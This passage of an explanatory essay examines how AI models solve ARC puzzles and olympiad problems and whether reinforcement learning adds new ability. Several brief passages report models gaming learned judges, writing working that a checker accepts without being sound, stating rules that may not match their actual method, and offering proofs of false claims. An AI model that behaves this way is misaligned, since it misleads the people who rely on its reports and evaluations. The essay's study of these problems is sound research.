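In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in the answers of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the 480 test items of ConceptARC and asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. One researcher classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong, and a second reviewed the decision. The human rules came from an earlier study, whose participants had written them after solving the same puzzles.

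The table gives results for models that received the grids as digits and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

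The last four columns show shares of the correct grids. About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids were based on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human score is lower than the 91% in the earlier study because it counts only first attempts.

o3 beat people on correct grids, but not clearly on correct grids with the intended rule. It managed that on 55% of the items. The human figure is between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were the intended ones.

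One of Claude's shortcuts closely resembled the invented example. The puzzle asked for the middle colour, and Claude's rule was to find the rarest values, sort them and return the second smallest. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule gives the right answer on every test input, so exposing it would require a different kind of input, such as one with a solid shape at the bottom.

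The audit depends on whether the stated rules describe how the models solved the puzzles. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched its grid, and 92% to 98% did. This makes the rules informative, but a model could still find the grid one way and then write a different rule that fits it. Classifying the rules also took judgment. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed 85% of the time on average.

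People also saw the puzzles as coloured pictures rather than digits. No colour is larger than another, so they could not use the number shortcuts. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they received digits. The models did far worse when given pictures. Even with Python, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right. It stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the items, but often then got the grid's dimensions or an object's position wrong. Scores can therefore underestimate a model's grasp of the rules as well as overestimate it.

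The models' use of shortcuts also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 of the items three times, each model's rule received the same classification in all three runs only about 55% of the time. Across all the settings the team tried with digits, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the items, so it could usually find that rule but didn't reliably choose it over other rules.

### Changing the symbols and adding test inputs

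If models rely on the digits, replacing them should lower their scores. Beger and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, a later model, on the public evaluation sets by replacing each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", which leaves every intended rule unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

Such a drop could come from shortcuts based on numbers or from familiarity with ARC's usual format, and rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. GPT-5.2 still kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so number shortcuts cannot explain most of that score.

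Testing the same rule on many inputs can also expose a shortcut. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each. Qwen3.5-27B, an open reasoning model, had the highest average accuracy, solving 63.5% of the inputs. But the best model got all ten inputs right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

Careless errors could produce the same gap, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the models often lack the right rule. Suppose a model finds the right rule for 71% of the puzzles and, on those puzzles, has an independent 90% chance of completing each grid correctly. It would get 64% of all inputs right (0.71 × 0.90), but all ten right on only 25% of the puzzles (0.71 × 0.90¹⁰). Both figures are close to the real ones, even though this model never uses a shortcut. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to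 check whether the wrong grids follow a consistent alternative rule or contain scattered mistakes.

*PotARCin* (2026) instead tests five kinds of competence with the same rule, because a model that has understood a rule should be able to do more than apply it to a new input. The benchmark includes subtly corrupted pairs of grids and 50 new handmade puzzles from outside the public ARC set.

### What a small solver implies about a large one

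The narrow solvers show that a system can reach certain scores without general reasoning, but not that a large model reaches them in the same way. A pocket calculator and a student can both multiply 17 by 24, but studying the calculator doesn't show how the student does it.

There is some direct evidence that the mechanisms differ. Mondorf and colleagues also tested two kinds of small network, TRM and VARC, which they had trained from scratch on their generated puzzles. VARC, from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026), treats a puzzle as translating one image into another. TRM scored 7.4% and VARC 17.6%, far below Qwen3.5-27B. On puzzles about putting things in order, Qwen scored 40% and both small networks scored about zero. If the large model used the same methods as the small ones, it should have had similar weaknesses.

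The researchers then examined the models' internal activity and found that puzzles clustered by the operation they required, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. Puzzles that involved movement were often close together even when their rules and scenes had little in common. This suggests that the models represent a general operation that many puzzles share. CompressARC cannot carry such a representation from one puzzle to the next, because it starts each puzzle with random parameters. The clusters matched broader concepts such as "inside and outside" much less closely. They also show only that information about the operation is present in the network, not that the model uses it to produce the answer.

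How much the small solvers weaken a large model's score as evidence of novel reasoning depends on the model's training. If it was trained on many ARC-like puzzles, it could have acquired the same specialised skills as Cognizant's network. That explanation is less plausible for a model that has seen few such puzzles, because CompressARC is the only network in the table that works without training on them, and it solves only a fifth of ARC-AGI-1.

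### How much a score narrows the choice

In the audit, a correct grid from o3 roughly doubled the odds that it had found the intended rule. The model stated that rule on about 57% of all 480 items, or odds of roughly 4 to 3, and on 73% of the items it answered correctly, or odds of about 8 to 3. An incorrect grid was more informative, since o3 had stated the intended rule in only 9% of those cases. For Claude, the figure was 30%, so there was still a fair chance that it had understood the puzzle when its grid was wrong.

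These numbers apply to easy puzzles and to models from 2025. Accidental fits should be rarer on the more complex puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A high score on hidden puzzles rules out some mechanisms, including recalling stored answers and guessing. It does not show whether the system worked with objects or with digits, whether it formed a rule or adjusted its parameters, or whether its methods would work on anything other than coloured grids.

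An unintended rule is also not evidence of retrieval. In one puzzle, the solver had to extract a single copy of a repeating pattern. o3's rule was to delete the background cells from each row, find the shortest sequence that generates the row by repetition, and then do the same for the list of rows. The rule fitted all the demonstrations but had nothing to do with the concept the designers were testing. A model that had memorised ARC's typical rules would have been more likely to name the usual one. Beger and colleagues think such rules appear when simpler patterns have failed and the model searches for more complicated descriptions that fit. Under the retrieval-plus-search account, a model should behave this way when it can check its rule only against a handful of examples.

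## How did AI systems reach gold level at the 2025 mathematical olympiad?

Unlike an ARC puzzle, which has demonstration pairs for testing a rule, an olympiad problem provides nothing to test a proof against. Reasoning models handled this badly in early 2025. After the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) that March, researchers gave its six problems to 11 reasoning models and graded the proofs by hand. *Proof or Bluff* (2025) reports that the models were substantially limited in their ability to write rigorous proofs. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) recall that some models put a box around an entire proof or assumed that every answer had to be a number. One would expect such habits from training that rewards only a correct final answer.

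Four months later, two companies announced gold-level scores at the IMO.

### What the companies reported

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the model followed the contestants' rules, including the time limits, and used no internet or other tools. OpenAI had not entered the competition. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former IMO medallists graded them.

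Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for Gemini Deep Think, which had solved the same five problems. IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they use for students. The score of 35 was exactly the gold threshold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold and five scored the full 42.

Google DeepMind had scored 28 points a year earlier with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a program can check every step of a proof. The computation then took two to three days. In 2025, both companies' models worked in ordinary language throughout, so no such program checked their proofs.

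The companies disclosed little about their methods. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, but OpenAI did not publish the method. Luong and Lockhart write that Google DeepMind trained its model with new reinforcement learning techniques on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems. It also gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. They do not say whether the model could consult the collection during the contest or only learned from it beforehand. Human contestants may not bring books, so consulting the collection would have given the model an advantage, although it could not have contained solutions to that year's problems.

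The IMO confirmed that Google DeepMind's answers were complete and correct, but did not examine the system that produced them. The score is therefore well established, but only the company has vouched for how much computation the system used and that it had no human help.

### Five approachable problems

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new abilities because the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. It uses ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from 5 for an easy olympiad problem to 50 for a "brutal" one. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, Chen rated five problems at 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth at 50.

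AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five they solved at the 2025 olympiad. AlphaProof had solved an IMO problem rated 40 for difficulty in 2024, and by May 2025 Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The medal threshold depends only on how well the human contestants do. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned that a gold medal might be uninformative if no problem happened to require much creativity.

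Problem 3, the hardest of the five, shows how far standard methods can go. It concerns a function f that turns each positive whole number into another, such that

f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a), for all positive whole numbers a and b

The solver has to find how large f(n) can be relative to n. The condition holds for every a and b, so the solver can set both to n, which shows that f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). The second term is a multiple of f(n), so f(n) must also divide n^n. Substituting prime numbers then shows that f either leaves every number unchanged or produces only powers of 2, and a little more work gives f(n) ≤ 4n. The two companies' models followed this route with minor variations, as people do. The problem was new, but a trained contestant would try each of these steps early on.

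In Problem 1, n straight lines have to cover a triangular array of points. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and contestants must find how many of the lines can be sunny. With four or more lines, one of them must run along a side of the triangle. Removing it leaves the same problem with n reduced by one, and this can be repeated until only three lines remain, a case that is easy to analyse.

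Chen rated this the easiest of the six problems and proves the reduction in one sentence, while the companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI attributes this difference to the models' lack of spatial intuition, which they could make up for with longer working. This is mild evidence against simple recall, because a model that had recalled the usual argument would probably have written a shorter proof.

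Researchers disagree about how much originality IMO problems demand. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, argue that the IMO's selection process filters out familiar problems, so the remaining ones require original insight rather than retrieval. Problem 3 is a counterexample to the claim that the selected problems all require such insight.

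The IMO's selection committee can reject a problem for resembling an earlier one only if it knows the earlier one. Balunovic and colleagues searched online for earlier versions of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a less selective contest, and found similar problems for eight. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that one of the problems AI systems solved from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős turned out to have appeared in China's 2012 IMO team selection test. Since mathematicians overlooked an old contest problem in a list of research questions, an IMO committee could presumably overlook an earlier problem that closely resembles a new one.

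### The problem both models missed

In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles may differ in size but may not overlap. The obvious arrangement leaves a diagonal uncovered and fills each row with one strip on each side of it, except the first and last rows, which need only one strip. This takes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles.

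On a four-by-four grid, the diagonal pattern takes six tiles, but five are enough if the uncovered squares are the second in the top row, the fourth in the second row, the first in the third row and the third in the bottom row. A two-by-two tile then fits in the centre, and four tiles of two squares each fill the rest of the border. On the full grid, the same pinwheel pattern uses 1,936 tiles of 45 by 45 squares and 176 smaller ones around the edge, for a total of 2,112, which is the minimum.

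Contestants also had to prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. In one proof, a is the length of the longest sequence of uncovered squares running down to the right, and b is the length of the longest running down to the left. By a theorem that Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935, a × b is at least 2025, so a + b is at least 45 + 45 = 90. The number of tiles is at least 2025 + a + b − 3, and therefore at least 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112.

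According to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on this problem and six solved it. Epoch AI infers that no language model even found the answer, 2,112.

Huang and Yang publish one failed attempt, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model proposed 4,048 tiles and then tried to prove that fewer were impossible. Its proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. The central tile in the four-by-four example violates this assumption because it is left of the uncovered square in the second row and right of the one in the third. Trying a few small grids would have exposed the mistake. Instead, the model settled on the first pattern it found and tried to justify it, much as other models later misidentified the games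 of ARC-AGI-3 as Tetris.

Epoch AI judges that Problem 6 required creativity, abstraction and a long argument all at once, whereas the other five mostly rewarded doing the obvious thing. This supports the claim that only Problem 6 demanded an original idea, although Problem 1 also requires a small insight, and the solution to Problem 6 relies partly on a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres that is standard olympiad material. The difficulty of Problem 6 lies in thinking of the pinwheel and in seeing that a theorem about sequences is relevant to tiles.

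The models may have failed Problem 6 because their search was too short to reach a rare combination of known ideas, or because they could not produce an idea that the solution needed.

### The same problems with public models

The MathArena project, run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tested six public models on the 2025 problems. Each model wrote 32 proofs for every problem and compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Human judges then graded the winning proof out of seven. The researchers ran the procedure four times and averaged the scores. The table gives the results for the two best models, along with Chen's ratings and the results of Huang and Yang's method.

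| Problem | Difficulty | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | solved |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | solved |
| 3 | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | solved |
| 4 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | solved |
| 5 | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | solved |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | failed |
| Total out of 42 | | 16.0 | 13.3 | five problems |

Neither model reached the 19 points needed for bronze, and none of the other four scored more than 7. Selecting among 32 proofs had already raised the scores considerably. One judge looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that without selection the scores would have been below 10%, or about four points.

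Huang and Yang got much more out of Gemini 2.5 Pro without retraining it. They noticed that it nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 intermediate tokens on a first draft, which is too few for a typical IMO problem. Their software therefore spreads the work over several requests:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour above reaching an answer and allow it to submit a partial result.
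2. It reviews and improves the draft, with a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. A verifier goes through the solution line by line and writes a bug report. It must not repair anything. It sorts problems into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a conclusion may be true but the proof does not establish it.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and removes complaints that are mistaken.
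5. The model revises the solution in the light of the report, or clarifies a passage if it disagrees with a complaint, and the verifier checks it again.

The verifier is the same language model with different instructions. The software accepts a proof only after it passes the verifier five times. If serious faults persist, the software rejects the attempt, and the researchers restart the procedure.

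In the first experiments, the researchers gave Gemini hints to use mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. They regarded these as general suggestions that narrowed the search. The hint for Problem 1 helped more than that, because reducing the problem from n lines to n − 1 is an induction and contains the main insight, so the first result depended partly on hints. The researchers later removed both hints and still got solutions, using more computation. The loop also solved the same five problems with Grok 4 and GPT-5, without hints.

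Huang and Yang judged the proofs themselves and published them in full. Epoch AI noted at the time that nobody had verified the result independently. MathArena's test at the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students is better evidence, because the contest took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% on its own, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 contestants. With the loop it scored 94.5% and would have come third.

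The comparison does not control for computation, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts, but the model's parameters were the same in both cases. Before the 2025 olympiad began, a public model could already produce everything needed to solve five of the problems, but it could not assemble a reliable proof in one pass. Poetiq's harness achieved a similar gain on ARC-AGI-2, though it had demonstration pairs to check against.

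### Training a model to check proofs

Kambhampati's group had found in 2024 that GPT-4's answers got worse when it criticized them itself, but Gemini's proofs got much better when Gemini did the same. Developers then began to train models directly to criticize their own work well.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learns both to write proofs and to verify them. Ordinary RLVR checks only the final answer, but this method uses a trained verifier to judge the whole proof. Meta-verification then checks whether the faults the verifier lists are real, because an untrained verifier tends to invent some. The developers reward the proof writer for finding and fixing faults in its own work before submitting it. As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to judge, so the developers use more computation to verify them and train a better verifier on the results.

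MathArena used the DeepSeekMath-V2 method with a related model, DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, on the 2025 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The official jury graded the solutions. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the score of 86% would have placed the model among the top three human participants.

A much smaller model reached a similar level in 2026. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, started from a 30-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for scientific reasoning. They first trained it, mostly to imitate DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, on 338,000 examples that included solutions, criticisms of solutions and repairs. The mathematics problems came from sources including Chen's teaching materials, the Art of Problem Solving website and competition textbooks.

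Reinforcement learning followed in two stages totaling 200 steps. The first used 8,967 problems with checkable answers. In the second, DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each complete proof with a reward of 1 or 0. When most attempts at a problem failed, the training software turned some of the failures into new exercises, in which the model had to find the error and write a corrected proof. It also stored rare successes so that the model could learn from them more than once. A model can learn to exploit weaknesses in a learned judge, a risk that DeepSeek had avoided in training R1-Zero. Li and colleagues filtered out garbled and repetitive answers before judging so that the model could not earn rewards with them.

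The finished model reached bronze level on the 2025 IMO when it wrote each proof in a single attempt, and scored 35 when it used a loop of checking and repair like Huang and Yang's. It also scored 35 on the 2026 USAMO, ten points above the gold threshold and equal to the best score among 340 human contestants. The researchers removed test problems from the training material, but the 2025 IMO had been public for months, so the newer USAMO is the more reliable test.

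These results make the gold scores of 2025 easier to understand. The method combines the material that human contestants study, practice in criticising and repairing proofs, and repeated attempts at each problem. But some of the skill came from the larger model that wrote the examples, so the results do not show how a model could acquire that skill without learning from another model.

### The 2026 olympiad

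In July 2026, Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores of 42 at the IMO in Shanghai. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 for each, but these results were not officially graded.

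*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) separates the effect of the model from that of the harness more carefully. The researchers ran five models on the six problems, first in each provider's own coding agent and then in a single harness, AutoFyn. Another leading model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 in its provider's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points, and Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs. A good harness therefore helps most when a model is already close to a solution, and it makes little difference to the strongest models of 2026.

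*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest view of such a loop. It describes NVIDIA's entry, which scored 30 points under official grading, one more than the gold threshold. The system worked only in ordinary language and used no tools. Three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote 384 proofs of each problem. Two of those versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the software accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. If none passed, the software sent the most promising proofs back for revision with the criticisms, which produced 192 revised proofs. This continued for up to eight rounds.

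The system solved four problems completely and got one point on each of the other two. It had generated 707 million tokens by the time it found the six proofs it submitted. The researchers let the search on Problem 6 continue past the deadline. After more than eight hours, it produced a better proof, which independent mathematicians thought was worth four points out of seven. The proof for Problem 3 did not improve.

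The researchers also tested the parts of the system on 30 other problems, most of them written for the purpose and never published. When only the ordinary version of the model wrote and judged proofs, the loop accepted proofs for five problems after the first round and for 23 after eight. Generating more proofs with the same version helped far less. Doubling one version's first-round attempts raised the score of the proofs it ranked highest from 135 to 139 points out of 210. Spending about the same computation on attempts by a second, differently trained version raised the total to 159. Repeated sampling is soon limited by what a model tends to propose, while criticism and attempts by a differently trained version can take the search further.

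### How far the checker can be trusted

Repeated checking works well if the checks make different mistakes. Suppose a verifier overlooks a flaw 30% of the time. If five checks were independent, all five would miss the flaw about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But if the verifier always overlooks that kind of flaw, five checks are no better than one.

Moshkov and colleagues found both patterns. They compared their verifiers with a jury of three models from other companies on 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult cases. Requiring all 16 judgments to agree let through 1.1% of the incorrect proofs, while requiring only 14 let through 17%. The strict rule also rejected 81% of the correct proofs, but this did less harm because rejected proofs could still be revised. Of the 25 proofs the system accepted, 23 were fully correct and one had a minor fault. The last was worthless because it relied on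 a false claim about symmetry and a counterexample refuted its answer, yet each version of the model gave it full marks in all eight judgments.

The AI graders were also too lenient on the two IMO problems that NVIDIA's system failed to solve. Both the system's own verifiers and the outside models awarded about two points more in total than the official graders did.

### Search with a checker, or a checker that reasons

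Retrieval plus search may explain the gold medals. On this account, a model knows the techniques that olympiad students learn, tries them in many combinations, and uses a learned checker to reject bad attempts and guide the next ones. This is consistent with the fact that most of the problems solved in 2025 were routine, and with the large gains from a loop that left Gemini's parameters unchanged. It is also consistent with the failure on Problem 6, where the right arrangement was not among the usual things to try. Retrieval alone probably doesn't explain the results, because recalling one stored procedure would not turn a model that scored 13 points into one that solves five problems.

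On the other reading, the search explanation only moves the reasoning into the checker. No fixed test settles whether a proof in ordinary language is valid, so a model that judges one has to work out whether each step follows from the previous ones in an argument it has never seen. Epoch AI was unimpressed by the problems but considered reliability the real achievement of 2025. Each company's model submitted a single solution to each of the five problems, and none of the solutions had a logical gap. A researcher at OpenAI also said that its model correctly judged that it had not solved Problem 6.

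Later models can check proofs, but some do so more accurately than others. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena compared three models' grades with scores that people had reviewed. GPT-5.4's grades were within one percentage point of the reviewed scores for every model it graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 86% when the reviewed score was 74%, and gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66% when the reviewed score was 47%. Opus solved far fewer problems than Gemini but graded more accurately, so skill at checking proofs does not simply follow from skill at writing them. This counts against the idea that checking ability is a by-product of stored solutions.

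A checker could still work partly by recognizing familiar steps and mistakes. Most steps in an olympiad proof are short and of familiar types, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of criticisms will have seen most of the usual mistakes. Such a checker might miss an error like the false symmetry claim. Models can also fail to check claims that they are able to check. When MathArena asked models to prove research claims it had altered to be false, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided offering a proof only 16% of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so 72% of the time.

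Solving a difficult problem requires finding ideas as well as checking them. A perfect checker could reject the false proof that the tiling needs 4,048 tiles and identify the faulty step, but the system would still need another way to come up with the pinwheel tiling.

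## Does reinforcement learning create new problem-solving ability or sharpen what was there?

A model that lacks an idea, such as the pinwheel tiling, might gain it through further training. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only answers that the model itself has written, so it may do no more than make the better ones more frequent. Alternatively, many rounds of RLVR may build up abilities that the base model lacked. For open models, researchers can compare the base and trained models directly by giving the base model many attempts at the problems that the trained model solves.

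### Success in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sampling exactly k answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate. Researchers can reduce the noise by sampling a larger number n, counting the c correct answers, and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If c of the n answers are correct, C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The second number divided by the first is the chance that k answers chosen at random are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56 ÷ 120, or about 53%.

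A user could obtain a pass@k score only with a way to recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. In effect, pass@k measures how often a search with a perfect checker would succeed.

Training can improve a model's score at small k (few attempts per problem) and lower it at large k (many attempts). For example, a base model might solve problems A and B 2% of the time each, then after training solve A 60% of the time and never solve B.

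| Attempts per problem | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model's success rate on a single attempt is 15 times the base model's, but with 35 or more attempts the base model solves more problems. Training could cause this loss without penalising the correct approach to B. In groups of eight answers, the base model solves B at least once only 15% of the time, so it learns nothing about B from most groups. Meanwhile, training on A and thousands of other problems changes the same parameters, which can make an already rare approach disappear.

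### Where the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost every comparison they made. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems that include pictures.

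The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues won a best paper runner-up award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and much of the later work addresses their findings.

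They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, keeping 821 others for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

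The fall in pass@256 over the first 150 steps is too small to mean much, and three of the other five training algorithms ended slightly above the base model on the test problems. The fall by step 450, about 43 of the 821 test problems, is more convincing. But by then, single-attempt accuracy was still rising quickly on the training problems and had almost stopped rising on the test problems. The model was fitting a small training set, which could explain some of the fall in pass@256.

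On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. These counts are sensitive to luck because the researchers set n, the number of answers sampled per problem, equal to the largest k they plotted. At that k, the pass@k formula no longer averages over samples. It gives 1 for any problem with at least one correct answer and 0 for the rest, so one lucky answer can raise an AIME score by 3.3 points.

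The researchers then measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P)

where P is the probability the base model gives to each token after reading everything before it. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions. They were therefore the kind of text that the base model tends to write.

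However, perplexity is an average over tokens, and a solution may depend on one decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. The test could easily miss a crucial step that the base model would almost never take, and such a step would be evidence that reinforcement learning can construct new ideas.

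By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that learned by imitating written solutions from the stronger R1, stayed well above its base model at every k. The same measure can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, which makes the absence of such an expansion after RLVR more informative.

These findings fit the retrieval-plus-search account well. The base model already produces complete solutions if sampled often enough, and a checker can pick them out. RLVR uses a checker during training to make those solutions likely on the first attempt. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly describe training as compiling the verifier's signal into the model. But the findings only address where the ability comes from, not what kind of ability it is. If pretraining had given the base model some capacity to construct new ideas, RLVR would sharpen that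 too, and the pass@k curves would look the same.

### Right answers from wrong working

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem, so a correct answer among a thousand samples is poor evidence that the model can solve the problem.

To address this weakness, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. For the trained model, the figure was four of six. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it was 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. This suggests that lucky guesses do not explain most of the hard problems the base model solved, though the AIME check covers very few problems.

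Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the same check on a much larger scale. They used a measure they call CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its working are correct. It uses the pass@k formula, except that c is the number of samples that pass both tests. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained further on 17,000 mathematics problems. They had a smaller reasoning model from DeepSeek judge the working of each solution several times, and they checked some of its judgments by hand.

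When only final answers were graded, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts (K) up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was smaller on two easier benchmarks, where the base model could already produce sound solutions, and there was no gain on Minerva, whose physics questions differ from the training problems.

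They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the working. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a problem have sound working. These reach the right answer 90% of the time, while solutions with faulty working reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, solutions with sound working get an average weight of +1.00, and those with faulty working get −0.43. Sound working becomes more common as long as it leads to the right answer more often than faulty working does.

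A faulty solution that reaches the correct answer by luck still gets a positive weight. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the training questions correctly nearly every time, but for a typical one of these questions, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. The training could not correct the faulty reasoning in the rest, because it makes no adjustment when all the answers sampled for a question are correct.

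The wider gap on CoT-Pass@K depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to write working in which this judge finds no error. Even if the judge is always right, a gap at 1,024 samples shows that the base model rarely writes sound solutions, not that it never does. If it wrote one in every 5,000 attempts, a sample of 1,024 would include none about four times out of five.

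Programming problems avoid the difficulty of lucky guesses, since a program that passes a full set of tests is seldom one. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA had trained by RLVR from a distilled model, solved more problems than that distilled model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, even at large K. A second trained model showed the same lead on the one version they report in detail, and all of that lead at large K came from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found no such lead for DeepCoder-14B, although it too started from a distilled model. RLVR can therefore expand the set of problems a model can solve, at least as measured by about a thousand samples, but it does not do so reliably.

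### Longer training

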